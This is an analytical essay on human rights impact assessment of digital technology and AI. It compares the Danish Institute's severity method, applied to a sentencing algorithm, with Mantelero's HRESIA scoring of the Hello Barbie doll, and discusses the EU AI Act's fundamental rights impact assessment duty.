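# Human rights impact assessment of digital technology and AI: methods and worked cases

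## What a human rights impact assessment is and how it ranks harm

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured process for finding, rating and addressing the harm that an activity does or may do to people's human rights. The activity is usually a company's, though a public authority buying a digital system can follow the same procedure. *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020), a handbook for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, puts rights-holders at the centre of the process. A rights-holder is anyone whose rights the activity may affect, whether or not they use the product. If strangers post a woman's home address on a social network and someone then turns up at her door, an assessment of that network has to count her even if she has no account.

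One of Kernell and Veiberg's everyday cases is a bank that decides to judge credit risk with an algorithm, using its own customer records and data from commercial providers. A conventional risk review of that project would cover default rates, lawsuits and reputation, whereas an HRIA starts with the applicants. Assessors ask whether the model refuses people of one ethnic origin more often than others in the same financial position, whether the people in the purchased data agreed to this use of it, and how children are affected if a parent cannot borrow. They take these questions to loan applicants, or to organisations that can speak for them, because desk research alone is unlikely to answer them. The findings should lead the bank to change the data it buys, the design of the model, the way a refused applicant can complain, or the decision to use the model at all. The Danish Institute for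 Human Rights' *Key principles for human rights impact assessment of digital business activities* also distinguishes HRIAs by this focus on risk to people rather than to the company.

Assessments vary a good deal in depth. For a 2018 assessment of Facebook's role in human rights harm in Sri Lanka, consultants spent about two weeks in the country and interviewed around thirty civil society organisations and other experts. They also sat in on focus groups that Facebook led with users. The company published an executive summary in 2020. The telecommunications firm Telia commissioned assessments of its subsidiaries in six Eurasian countries after announcing that it planned to sell them. Each took about two months, and the work included roughly 50 interviews. Kernell and Veiberg list both as illustrations and decline to vouch for their quality, which seems wise because users may well hold something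 back when they discuss a platform's harms in front of its staff.

### Origins, and what the UN Guiding Principles require

Human rights impact assessment predates its use on digital technology. Its designers modelled it on environmental and social impact assessment, the kind of study done before building a mine, a dam or a pipeline. A mine has a fixed site, and an assessor can visit the people who live nearby. According to Kernell and Veiberg, most guidance as late as 2020 still dealt with physical sites and supply chains. The people a credit model affects, by contrast, can live anywhere, and many of them never learn that a model has scored them. Two attempts to adapt the procedure to products like this are the Danish Institute's method, illustrated with a sentencing algorithm, and the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero's HRESIA model, which he applies to a talking doll.

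The vocabulary for judging harm comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject, developed the principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011. They have three parts: the duty of states to protect people from abuse by companies and other third parties, the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and access to remedy for those harmed. The principles create no new obligations in international law, but the responsibility they set out for companies applies to every firm, whatever its size or sector, and goes beyond compliance with local law. It also covers all internationally recognised human rights, so a technology company cannot decide at the outset that only privacy and free expression concern it.

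Under the Principles, companies must carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four parts. A company assesses its actual and potential impacts on human rights, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and communicates all this outside the company. The assessment should draw on human rights expertise and meaningful consultation with the people at risk. Its aim, according to the United Nations commentary, is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations".

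None of this requires a company to carry out an HRIA as such. The company must assess its impacts, but it may choose the form of the assessment. Due diligence is continuous and covers the whole business, whereas an HRIA examines one product or project, often in one country, at a particular point in time. Kernell and Veiberg recommend an HRIA where due diligence has already found a heightened risk, or at moments such as the launch of an untested technology or entry into a country with weak protections. They also warn against the common mistake of treating the finished report as the end of the work and not acting on its recommendations.

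### Causing, contributing, being linked

A company can be involved in harm in three ways, and its obligations under the Principles depend on which applies. It *causes* harm when its own acts or omissions bring the harm about. It *contributes* to harm when its conduct helps another party cause it. It is *directly linked* to harm when it has done neither, but a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services. Business relationships include those with partners, suppliers, others in the value chain, and government agencies.

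The bank could be in all of these positions. If its own scoring rule refuses applicants because of their ethnic origin, the bank causes the discrimination. If it presses a data provider for increasingly detailed data on people's spending, knowing that the provider can get it only by ignoring people's refusal to consent, the bank contributes to an invasion of privacy. If the provider has gathered some of its records through secret tracking, without the bank's prompting or knowledge, the bank is directly linked to that tracking through the records it bought.

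A company that causes harm should stop it and provide or cooperate in a remedy. A company that contributes to harm should end its contribution, take part in the remedy, and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. Leverage means the ability to change the wrongful practices of the party doing the harm. A company that is only directly linked to the harm should also use its leverage, but the Principles do not oblige it to provide the remedy itself. If it has no leverage, it can try to build some, for instance by offering the supplier incentives or acting with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do.

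The Principles contain no test for distinguishing between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. It is unclear, for example, how hard the bank had to press its data provider before the provider's methods became partly the bank's responsibility. The distinction matters because a firm that admits a link but denies a contribution accepts that it should use its influence, but avoids the responsibility to repair the damage. In digital supply chains, where one company gathers the data, another trains the model and a third uses it, firms therefore have a strong reason to argue that they are only linked to a harm.

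### Scale, scope and remediability

Severity is how bad an impact is. The United Nations commentary divides it into scale, scope and "irremediable character", the last of which is easier to work with as its opposite, remediability.

*Scale* is how grave the harm is for the people it affects. A wrongly refused mortgage that leaves a family without a home is a far graver harm than the inconvenience of a wrongly refused overdraft, even if the same model made the same mistake in both cases.

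*Scope* is how many people the harm affects, or what share of a group. A faulty rule at one small lender may affect a few dozen applicants, while the same rule in software used by every bank in the country will affect nearly everyone who tries to borrow. (Scope is unrelated to scoping, the early step in which assessors set the limits of their study.) Even a small firm can make software that harms a very large number of people. The Principles allow small companies simpler procedures, but not where their impacts are severe.

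*Remediability* is how far the people harmed can return to their earlier position or an equivalent one. The bank can reopen a wrongly refused application and grant the loan. It can do much less for customers whose medical debt records have leaked, because nobody can take back the copies.

These components can rank the same harms differently, and the Principles give no formula for combining them. Assessors have to argue out, for example, whether it is worse for one family to lose its home or for a hundred thousand people to permanently lose a little privacy. There is also no absolute threshold for severity. Under the commentary, severity is relative to the other impacts the company has identified, so if a company looked for few harms, the worst one on its list may not be the worst one it causes. The components also leave out likelihood, so methods that rate risk have to add it separately.

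The ranking mainly sets the order in which a company addresses its adverse impacts. The company should address all of them, even those that rank low. Where it cannot address them at the same time, it should begin with the most severe and with those that delay would make irremediable. For the bank, that could mean closing a leak of customer data today and retraining the biased model next month, even if the model is doing more damage at present, because each day of delay leaks more records that cannot be recovered.

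Kernell and Veiberg also want companies to use severity to choose which products receive an HRIA, since no large company can study everything in depth. A less severe harm may therefore never get its own study. It would still fall under the company's ordinary due diligence, but fewer people would be looking for it.

Benefits do not enter the ranking either. Under the United Nations commentary, a company's work to promote human rights does not offset a failure to respect them elsewhere. Suppose the bank's model brings credit to 50,000 people whom its loan officers used to turn away, but refuses 500 others because of their origin. A cost-benefit analysis might approve the model on those numbers. In an HRIA, the 500 refusals remain a harm that the bank has to address, and the 50,000 loans do nothing to reduce it. The rule does not forbid the bank to use the model. Because an HRIA covers only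 harm, it would be lopsided as a general appraisal of a useful technology. Technology assessment, a separate practice, examines both positive and negative effects.

### Data protection assessments and ethics reviews

Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) and ethics reviews overlap with an HRIA but do not replace it. A DPIA, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires for high-risk processing of personal data, covers only a company's data processing. According to Kernell and Veiberg's comparison, it also covers fewer rights and requires much less consultation, and the organisation need not publish it. An ethics review can cover more, but it has no agreed standard. Those who run it choose the ethical framework, and the least rigorous version is just a discussion among project managers. Mantelero (2026) notes in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* that even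 the traditional ethics review of EU research does not specifically focus on fundamental rights.

### The duty under Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Part of this practice is about to become law in the European Union. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using a high-risk system. In the 2024 wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies and to private entities that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also applies to organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or risk for some kinds of insurance. The bank would therefore have to carry out a FRIA, but a company that only develops and sells such a system would not.

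Most private employers would also fall outside Article 27. The Act lists employment as a high-risk field, but a private recruitment firm that ranks candidates by analysing their voices is not a public body, does not provide public services, and does not lend or insure. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and gaps like this support its criticism. Unlike the Guiding Principles, Article 27 is legally binding, but it covers far fewer organisations. Deployers that have already done a DPIA need not repeat it. Under Article 27(4), in the 2024 text reprinted by the data protection firm DATUREX, the FRIA complements the DPIA where the DPIA already meets part of the obligation.

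The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the rules for this class of high-risk systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Deployers do not yet have the final template for the assessment. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft, along with draft notes on who must carry out the assessment and when. The draft template is a questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office prepared with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Commission's notice, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, invites comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers who wanted to test the draft on one of their own systems had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. Once the template is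 final, deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, of the results. They will also have to update the assessment if it goes out of date while the system is in use.

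## The Danish Institute's method, applied to a sentencing algorithm

The Danish Institute's guidance has one part for each phase of an assessment. The part on analysing impacts, Kernell and Veiberg's *Phase 3* (2020), contains a short worked case. A company has developed an algorithm that a country's judges consult when sentencing. It estimates how likely a defendant is to flee or offend again, and the defendant cannot appeal either estimate. Kernell and Veiberg name no country or company, and they work through only one step, rating severity. Their general instructions show what the other steps would involve.

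The five phases are planning and scoping; data collection and context analysis; analysis of impacts; prevention, mitigation and remediation; and reporting and evaluation. Assessors engage with rights-holders and other stakeholders in every phase, and can return to an earlier phase when they learn something new.

### Setting limits and gathering evidence

Kernell and Veiberg think an HRIA is feasible only if it has clear limits of place, product and life-cycle stage. For the sentencing algorithm, that could mean assessing only this tool, in the courts of one country, at a stage such as design, sale or use. Before launch, the developer can still change the model or abandon it, but no defendant can yet report any experience of it. After a year of use, assessors can examine real sentences, but some of the people harmed are already in prison.

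Wherever assessors draw these limits, the guidance does not cover labour rights in the hardware supply chain, physical infrastructure (including the climate effects of data centres), jobs lost to automation, or labour rights in the gig economy. Kernell and Veiberg concede that the omitted topics may be highly relevant. The omissions matter little for a sentencing tool, but an assessment of software that replaces call-centre staff would miss what the staff would probably consider the main harm.

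Scoping is mostly desk research. In Kernell and Veiberg's *Phase 1* (2020), it covers the product and its possible uses, the state of human rights where people will use it, and the stakeholders. Assessors of the sentencing algorithm would ask whether courts might also use it for parole, how those courts have treated minorities, and whether defendants have any practical way to challenge a score.

Much of this requires local knowledge. In one example from the guidance, a law clinic from the University of Connecticut interviewed 15 human rights defenders in Guatemala and monitored social media accounts. Attackers often called the defenders "terrorists", which Facebook's rules allowed, but in Guatemala the word recalls the government's genocidal campaign against indigenous people in the 1980s, so it works as an ethnic attack. An assessor at company headquarters could easily miss this. In a sentencing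 model, a variable such as prior arrests can be just as misleading to an assessor who does not know which neighbourhoods the police patrol.

The results of scoping feed into the terms of reference, a document that sets out the assessment's purpose, methods, team, budget and timetable. It should also provide for a plan to act on the findings.

In the second phase, the team collects its own evidence through interviews, focus groups and online consultations. Kernell and Veiberg's *Phase 2* (2020) likens this evidence to the baseline study in other kinds of impact assessment, except that assessors judge the product against international human rights law rather than the existing situation. If judges already gave indigenous defendants unfairly long sentences, an algorithm that exactly reproduced that pattern would still fail the assessment.

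The team should break its data down by group, because averages can hide discrimination. Kernell and Veiberg give the example of a credit-scoring system that receives very few complaints overall, but most of them come from one ethnic minority.

Defendants cannot always supply the evidence themselves, because a defendant who sees only their own sentence cannot tell whether the algorithm treats a whole group more harshly. The guidance therefore allows for proxies, which are organisations that know the issue and can speak for the people affected. For the sentencing algorithm, public defenders and indigenous organisations would be obvious choices. They may well notice a pattern that no single defendant could see, though they are less able to describe what two extra years in prison did to a particular family. Assessors should consider everyone's perceptions but not treat them as decisive, since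 people can feel wronged when nobody has violated their rights, and can suffer a violation without knowing it.

### The severity table

In the third phase, assessors list the actual and potential impacts, identify the rights at stake and establish how the company is involved. A developer that is at first only linked to a harm may come to contribute to it if it knows about the harm and does nothing. Severity determines the order of action, so a grave harm to which the company is only linked can come before a milder one that it helped to cause.

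Kernell and Veiberg suggest rating each impact from A (the most severe) to C on three components: scope, scale and irremediability.

| Rating | Scope | Scale | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | More than 20% of the total population in the area of impact, or more than 50% of an identifiable group | Possible death, or effects on mental or physical health that could significantly reduce quality of life or lifespan. This includes privacy harms that seriously affect personal security or health | Difficult: remedy is hard or impossible, or technically complex; the affected group has little acceptance of it; the business partner involved has low capacity to provide it; or nothing can replace the loss |
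| B | More than 10% of the total population, or 10–50% of an identifiable group | Tangible infringement of access to basic necessities such as education or livelihood; harm to cultural, economic, natural or social aspects of life that the group or experts value highly; or harm to the delivery of public services that are a priority for livelihoods, health or safety | Moderate: remedy is possible but not easy; the technical requirements are simpler; the group accepts it; the business partner can provide it with some support |
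| C | More than 5% of the total population, or less than 10% of an identifiable group | All other impacts | Easy: the technical requirements are simple; the group accepts the remedy; the business partner has the capacity to provide it |

An identifiable group is any subdivision that makes sense in the context, such as women users or a religious minority. The method uses group percentages because a harm that is rare overall can be common in one group. If a problem affects 0.1% of a platform's users, but those users make up 25% of a religious minority, Kernell and Veiberg consider the 25% figure more relevant, which corresponds to a B in the table.

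Vulnerability is part of scale, because the same event can do more damage to one person than to another. A biased credit decision is worse for a poor applicant than for a rich one who can afford to appeal. Assessors may also list vulnerability separately to show how they have considered it.

The table has no column for likelihood. Assessors consider it only when a company has found several severe potential impacts and cannot deal with them all at once. They then ask whether anyone has an incentive to misuse the product, whether users have the skill to do so, whether the developer understands human rights well enough to design around the problem, and whether local law makes the harm more or less probable. Limiting the role of likelihood in this way stops a company from dismissing a grave harm as unlikely, but it also means that an unlikely disaster can take priority over a moderate harm that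 is almost certain to happen.

### How the algorithm scores

The sentencing algorithm receives a B for scope. Kernell and Veiberg reason that the absolute number of people affected may be small if the algorithm is highly accurate and only assists the judge. But those people are mainly indigenous and belong to a group the assessors have identified as vulnerable.

The rating for scale is A because the algorithm affects the right to a fair trial of everyone a judge sentences with its help. The harm is even more serious for indigenous defendants because the algorithm also discriminates against them.

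Irremediability gets a B. A court can change a discriminatory sentence, which repairs part of the harm, but it cannot give back lost years of family life. Imprisonment may also limit a person's job opportunities for life and do lasting damage to their mental health.

The paper suggests that, overall, this might count as a high-severity impact. The harm is ongoing, it falls mainly on a vulnerable group, and some harms, such as excessive prison sentences, cannot be fully remedied.

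The overall rating of "high" is surely right, but it does not follow from the table. The guidance has no rule for combining B, A and B, and it gives an overall judgement for only this combination out of a possible 27. It does state that an impact can be severe on one component alone, so perhaps the A for scale is enough. But that A is the hardest of the three ratings to justify, because the table reserves A for death and serious effects on health, and the reason given here is an unfair trial. Read literally, the table would put an unfair trial that harmed nobody's health or livelihood under "all other impacts", with a C. An assessor could defend the A by citing prison's effects on mental health, but Kernell and Veiberg mention these only under irremediability. It would be simpler to amend the table so that wrongful loss of liberty is an A in its own right.

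A different problem with the scope rating is that its percentages are meaningless until someone defines the population. The worked case contains no percentages, so the figures here are invented. In a country of 5 million people, courts sentence 20,000 defendants a year with the algorithm's help. Of these defendants, 3,000 are indigenous, and 600 of them receive longer sentences because of the algorithm. Those 600 people are 0.012% of the country's population, far below the 5% of the total population needed for a C. Measured as a share of a group instead, they are 3% of all the defendants (a C) and 20% of the indigenous defendants (a B). If the algorithm labelled 900 indigenous defendants as high-risk, including these 600, they are 67% of that group (an A). All of these percentages are correct, so assessors can change the rating by choosing a different group. They could limit this freedom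 by naming the groups during scoping, before they know the results.

There is also some double counting. Most of the people affected are indigenous, and this fact supports the rating for scope, makes the scale worse, and appears again in the overall judgement. This is defensible in a prose argument, but a team that converted the letters into points and added them up would count the same fact several times.

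Severity is also relative, and only one impact is rated here, so "high" cannot show how it ranks against others. To use the method as intended, a team would have to compare the unfair sentences with other impacts, such as a leak of defendants' psychiatric records, and decide which to address first.

Kernell and Veiberg rely on professional judgement, human rights expertise and dialogue with the people affected or their representatives to settle such questions, rather than on the table alone. This is reasonable, because a formula would need weights for liberty, privacy and health, and choosing them would involve the same judgement in a less visible form. However, two competent teams may rank the same harms differently. The written reasons are more useful than the letters because, under the guidance, assessors should explain any departure from the rights-holders' own view of severity.

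### From findings to remedy

Kernell and Veiberg's *Phase 4* (2020) adapts a sequence common in other impact assessments: avoid the harm if possible, otherwise reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them only where nothing else works. In the sentencing case, the developer could avoid the harm by withdrawing the tool, or reduce it by retraining the model and helping courts explain scores to defendants. Restoring people to their earlier position would require courts to review past sentences, which the developer has no power to do.

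The developer does have leverage over its customers. It can forbid certain uses in its contracts, reserve the right to check how customers use the product, train them, and sell only to approved buyers. Kernell and Veiberg say that a bank that finds its credit scoring discriminates against ethnic minorities should stop using the system immediately until it has fixed the problem. But for a developer that learns its customers' use of an algorithm produces highly biased outcomes, their example recommends only giving the customers information and guidance. That seems much too weak when the outcome is a prison sentence, and a developer that took the "high" rating seriously would suspend the tool.

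The company then needs a management plan that assigns each measure to specific people who have the time and money to carry it out. It also needs a way for people to complain, and monitoring to check whether the measures work. For an algorithm that assists decisions, monitoring can include regularly checking its outputs for bias.

In the last phase the company publishes a report on the methods and their limitations, the findings and their severity, and the measures planned, with deadlines and the people responsible. Kernell and Veiberg's *Phase 5* (2020) allows a summary or private meetings instead, ideally as a temporary substitute, where full publication could put participants at risk or hinder the company's work on human rights with business partners or the government. The first exception is plainly necessary, but the second is awkward for a sentencing algorithm because the business partner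 is the government, which may have good reason to prefer that the findings stay private. After publication, the team should ideally return to the same stakeholders to find out whether the measures have worked.

### Who controls the assessment

The company whose product is being assessed usually commissions the assessment, but Kernell and Veiberg say the assessment team should always be independent of the company. A company representative may join some of the work, but the independent team should interview rights-holders, analyse the findings, and write the report and recommendations. Staff assessing their own employer would find it hard to recommend anything expensive. The terms of reference can also specify that the company may correct factual errors and suggest improvements while the team keeps editorial control.

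These rules protect the text of the report reasonably well, but they do less to limit the company's power to choose the consultants, set their budget and decide which internal data they see. Kernell and Veiberg recognise a similar dilemma in monitoring, where the company is expected to pay but its funding makes the results less credible. They suggest that an independent or multi-stakeholder body could help administer the funds. The same arrangement would make sense for the assessment itself.

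### What happened after 2020

The 2020 text was a first version. In a second phase, expected in 2020–2021, the guidance would be applied in practice, the lessons shared and the text revised. The project page, the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Human rights impact assessment of digital activities*, gives 2021 as the end date and invites feedback, but mentions no new edition. When the Institute later reissued the guidance's ten key criteria on a separate page, that page still referred to the 2020 publication and mentioned no revision. Neither page reports how the method performed in the trial, if the trial took place.

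Better evidence exists on what organisations do without such a method. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), covers AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. It draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, as well as focus groups and interviews with rights-holders. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* puts the number of interviews at 38, which is fewer than two for each combination of country and field. A study of this size can show how people think about rights, but not how common each practice is. The timing also matters, because the interviews coincided with the adoption of the AI Act and a period of uncertainty about it, according to *Assessing high-risk artificial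 intelligence*, Van der Have's (2025) slide presentation of the research.

FRA (2025) found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or mitigate risks to fundamental rights systematically. Providers were generally aware of privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many did not consider other rights. For example, providers of systems that assess children's reading often failed to consider the right to education. Similarly, the developer of a sentencing algorithm might test it for ethnic bias but not consider how it affects the right to a fair trial.

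Many providers also relied on human oversight to control the risks, although the people overseeing a system may trust its output too much or miss its mistakes. This weakens part of the reasoning in the sentencing case, which was that few people would be affected because a judge is involved. If judges tend to follow the score, the number could be much larger. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only when well-resourced, independent bodies with expertise in fundamental rights oversee it. This goes further than the Danish guidance, which relies on an independent team.

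On 12 December 2025, eight days after the FRA study, the Danish Institute and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) released *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which covers the assessment that Article 27 of the AI Act requires. Like the 2020 guidance, it has five phases and rests on international human rights standards, alongside regional ones. It has a narrower audience, mainly deployers of high-risk systems and public authorities in particular. The 2020 guidance mostly addresses companies, though it was also open to public bodies, including those buying automated systems for courts. Under the new guide, the court service that wants to use a sentencing algorithm is the natural body to assess it.

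ECNL also differs in its phases, combining the analysis of impacts and their mitigation in a single phase after planning and scoping. In this phase, assessors use scenarios to identify risks, then rate the severity and likelihood of each. Likelihood is therefore a regular part of the assessment, not just a way to choose between severe harms. This suits a deployer, who knows more than a developer about how often staff will use the system and on whom, but it also makes it easier to play down a grave harm as improbable.

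The next phase covers the deployment decision and public reporting, and monitoring and review come later. Making the decision a separate step improves on the 2020 sequence, where abandoning a product is just one possible way of avoiding harm. ECNL insists that the assessment inform this decision and not merely justify it afterwards. A court service would therefore have to decide whether to use the algorithm at all before any judge saw a score.

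## Mantelero's HRESIA model, applied to a talking doll

Mantelero wants the assessment to begin earlier still, while designers are deciding what the product will do. In his view, most existing HRIAs come too late, because they evaluate an activity already under way and then recommend corrections. He also considers them too large. *Beyond Data* (Mantelero, 2022) gives the example of the Bisha mine in Eritrea, where an assessment began in July 2013, produced its final report in February 2014 and led to an audit in 2015. A mine that changes a whole region may justify that much work, but Mantelero expects most AI projects to be far smaller, often the work of small companies, even if each project collects data on thousands of people.

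Much of the traditional procedure is also irrelevant to such products. Assessors of recruitment software do not need to ask about land rights, and Mantelero thinks that for a personal device they can greatly reduce the interviews too. Cutting interviews is riskier than skipping questions about land rights, because designers can tell for themselves that their software does not affect land rights, but they cannot work out alone how a six-year-old understands a toy that records.

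Mantelero (2018), in *AI and Big Data*, argues that data protection assessments focus too narrowly on data processing, while social and ethical impact assessments are too detailed for general use. He also does not want a separate procedure for each technology, because the same rights are at stake whether a company calls its product big data, AI or a smart device.

### The parts of the model

Mantelero's alternative is the Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA). The 2018 design has a questionnaire for the developer to complete and, for complicated cases, a specially appointed committee of experts. The 2022 book adds a detailed HRIA module with a scoring system.

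The model includes a social and ethical part because human rights law mostly protects individuals, while data-driven systems often act on groups. For example, police software that keeps sending patrols to one neighbourhood may leave the residents worse off as a community, even if none of them could prove in court that the police had violated their rights. The committee considers such effects and applies general values to the particular product, much as a research ethics committee does with a proposed experiment. Affected people and other stakeholders should be able to contribute, and the developer should be open about the assessment, although it may withhold trade secrets.

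Ethical values supplement human rights in this model. Mantelero distrusts free-standing ethics guidelines because their drafters rarely explain why they chose one ethical framework over another and may present local values as universal.

HRESIA is voluntary. Mantelero had earlier proposed a mandatory assessment, but businesses found it too burdensome, and he concluded that they would accept a voluntary one more readily. They probably would, but the firms with the most to hide can skip it. FRA later found that self-assessment works only under independent oversight, which is a serious objection to this part of the design. Mantelero requires independent assessors for large-scale projects, but not for a product like the doll.

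Mantelero also sets a limit on the model. If nobody can yet estimate the consequences of a technology, which he believes is true of some uses of facial recognition, a proper impact assessment is impossible, and governments should consider restrictions or a ban instead.

### How the scoring works

The HRIA module begins with scoping, in which assessors establish what the product does, where the company will sell it, whose rights it may affect and how courts in those markets have ruled on those rights. Assessors then give each affected right four ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 4, which has no middle value for them to settle on.

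| Rating | Probability of harm | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to reverse the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | Improbable or highly improbable | Few or very few of the identified rights-holders | Minor | No real problem, such as time spent correcting information |
| 2 (medium) | May occur | Some of them | Significant | A few difficulties, such as extra costs, fear or stress |
| 3 (high) | Highly probable | The majority | Serious | Serious difficulties, such as economic loss or worsening health |
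| 4 (very high) | Highly likely | Almost all of them | Serious or even irreversible | May be impossible, as with death or long-term psychological illness |

Probability and exposure together give the likelihood score.

| | Probability 1 | Probability 2 | Probability 3 | Probability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exposure 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Exposure 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
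| Exposure 4 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

Gravity and effort give the severity score in the same way.

| | Gravity 1 | Gravity 2 | Gravity 3 | Gravity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Effort 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Effort 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Effort 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Mantelero gives no formula for the scores, which are neither sums nor products of the ratings. Probability counts for slightly more than exposure. A highly likely harm to some people scores 9, whereas a possible harm to almost everyone scores 7.

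The book uses shading to sort the scores into low, medium, high and very high. In the doll case, likelihood scores of 1 and 2 are low, 3 is medium and 12 is very high, while a severity score of 1 is low and scores of 3 and 5 are medium. A last table combines the likelihood and severity levels, rather than the scores, into an overall impact level for the right. For example, very high likelihood and medium severity give a high impact.

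The developer then looks for ways to reduce the risk and reassesses the risk to each right. It also records any legal factor that excludes a risk, such as a law that makes the harmful feature compulsory. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer repeats the cycle.

### Rating Hello Barbie

Hello Barbie was an internet-connected doll that Mattel made for the English-speaking market. A child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and software run by Mattel's partner ToyTalk chose a reply from more than 8,000 lines written by people. The system stored the recordings and used past conversations to suggest games and topics. Parents could listen to the recordings, share them or delete them. Mattel stopped selling the doll after concerns arose about its security.

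Mantelero's assessment is hypothetical. He imagines what the manufacturer would have found if it had used his model during design, and he infers the views of parents and regulators from their documented reactions to the real product.

For privacy and data protection, Mantelero rates probability at 3 because the conversations were long and largely unsupervised and the company kept a lot of data. He rates exposure at 4 because the default settings put every user at risk. Likelihood is therefore 12, or very high. He rates gravity at 3 because the users were young children, they might reveal sensitive information, and other companies handled the recordings. Mattel said that the doll did not ask for a child's name, but Mantelero cites an exchange in which the script led up to a question about the child's middle name. He rates effort at only 2 because parents could supervise the doll, delete recordings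 and talk to the child. Severity is therefore 5, or medium, and the overall level is high.

Freedom of thought is at stake because the doll's lines could convey values, as in "It's so cool that you want to be a mom someday". Parents can look through a book before they give it to a child, but hardly any would read 8,000 lines of dialogue. Mantelero rates probability and exposure at 2, and gravity and effort at 1, because few of the lines were value-laden and those few were not very controversial. The overall level is medium, but this depends on the fixed script. He expects a much higher risk from a doll with AI-generated speech.

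Mantelero sets exposure at 2 because many cultures accept the values in the script. This is an odd reason, since exposure is supposed to measure how many people a harm may reach. The same reason also helps to lower the gravity rating, so he counts it twice.

The third right is psychological and physical safety, which a hacker could threaten by speaking to a child through the doll. Probability is 2 because the doll was easy to hack but offered attackers little reward. Exposure is 1 because children mostly played with it at home or in other supposedly safe places. Gravity and effort are both 2. Low likelihood and medium severity again give a medium impact.

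### What the safeguards change

For privacy, Mantelero proposes leaving the recording functions off until a parent turns them on, removing lines that encourage children to share personal information, storing less data, and not using the conversations for marketing. Staff should also stop reviewing conversations to improve the product. To protect freedom of thought, he recommends a more diverse writing team, a visual map of the doll's content, and settings that let parents change some of it. Encryption and strong authentication would make hacking harder.

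| Right | Likelihood before | Severity before | Level before | Likelihood after | Severity after | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | 12, very high | 5, medium | High | 1, low | 3, medium | Medium |
| Freedom of thought | 3, medium | 1, low | Medium | 2, low | 1, low | Low |
| Psychological and physical safety | 2, low | 3, medium | Medium | 1, low | 3, medium | Medium |

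(The book's own summary lists the final privacy likelihood as medium, although its text and ratings make it low. The overall level is medium either way.)

The improvement is modest because the real doll already had several of these safeguards, including the fixed script and encryption. Even so, the fall in privacy likelihood from 12 to 1 looks too large. It depends on lowering exposure from 4 to 1, on the argument that only special circumstances such as an attack would now put users at risk. But the doll would still record every child who used it. If exposure stayed at 4 and only probability fell to 1, the likelihood score would be 4.

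Mantelero argues that the product's history supports his ranking, because the main worries about the doll concerned personal data and hacking. But he knew that history when he chose the ratings, so the agreement is weak evidence that a design team would have reached the same result in advance. He also rates hacking as only a medium risk, even before the safeguards, although he names it as one of the main reasons Mattel withdrew the doll.

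The book's other case is Sidewalk Labs' plan for a data-driven district on Toronto's waterfront, where one company would have had an overview of many systems covering transport, buildings and public services. The systems' combined effect on residents could exceed the sum of their separate effects, so Mantelero calls for assessing them together as well as individually.

### Where the number of people counts

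The doll's privacy risk is rated differently under the Danish severity table. Neither Mantelero nor the Danish Institute has applied the table to the doll, so these ratings are only one possible reading. Scope is an A because the doll records every child who uses it, far more than half of an identifiable group. Scale is a C because most of the recordings are harmless chatter, and their loss would not damage a child's health, security or education. Irremediability is a B because parents can delete the stored files, but nobody can be sure of recovering a leaked copy.

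Both methods make privacy a priority, but for different reasons. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the number of people affected is part of severity, so the A for scope makes the harm more severe. In HRESIA, that number raises likelihood instead, and severity remains medium. The difference hardly matters for a mild harm to a great many people.

It matters much more when a grave harm is almost certain but affects very few people. A child might tell the doll about a parent's violence, and that parent can listen to the recording. For this child, the harm is highly likely (4), serious or irreversible (4), and perhaps impossible to undo (4). But only a few of the doll's users are in this position, so exposure is 1. The severity score is 12, the maximum, while the likelihood score is only 4 out of 15. An improbable harm to almost every user would get the same likelihood score, even though probably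 nobody would suffer it and this child almost certainly will be harmed.

In the Danish table, the same case gets a C for scope and an A for both scale and irremediability. An impact can be severe on one component alone, so the small number of children affected does not offset the other ratings. In HRESIA, the small number can only lower the final level, although that level may still be high.

Assessors can avoid this by rating children with violent parents as a separate group, which gives an exposure of 4 and a likelihood of 15. But they have to think of that group first, and Mantelero did not. He treats parental access mainly as a safeguard. He also recommends ending most human review of conversations, although under Mattel's policy the company could cooperate with the police if a reviewer found a child in danger. Ending most review improves privacy for most children but removes one of the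 few chances for someone to notice a child who needs help.

### Do the numbers add precision?

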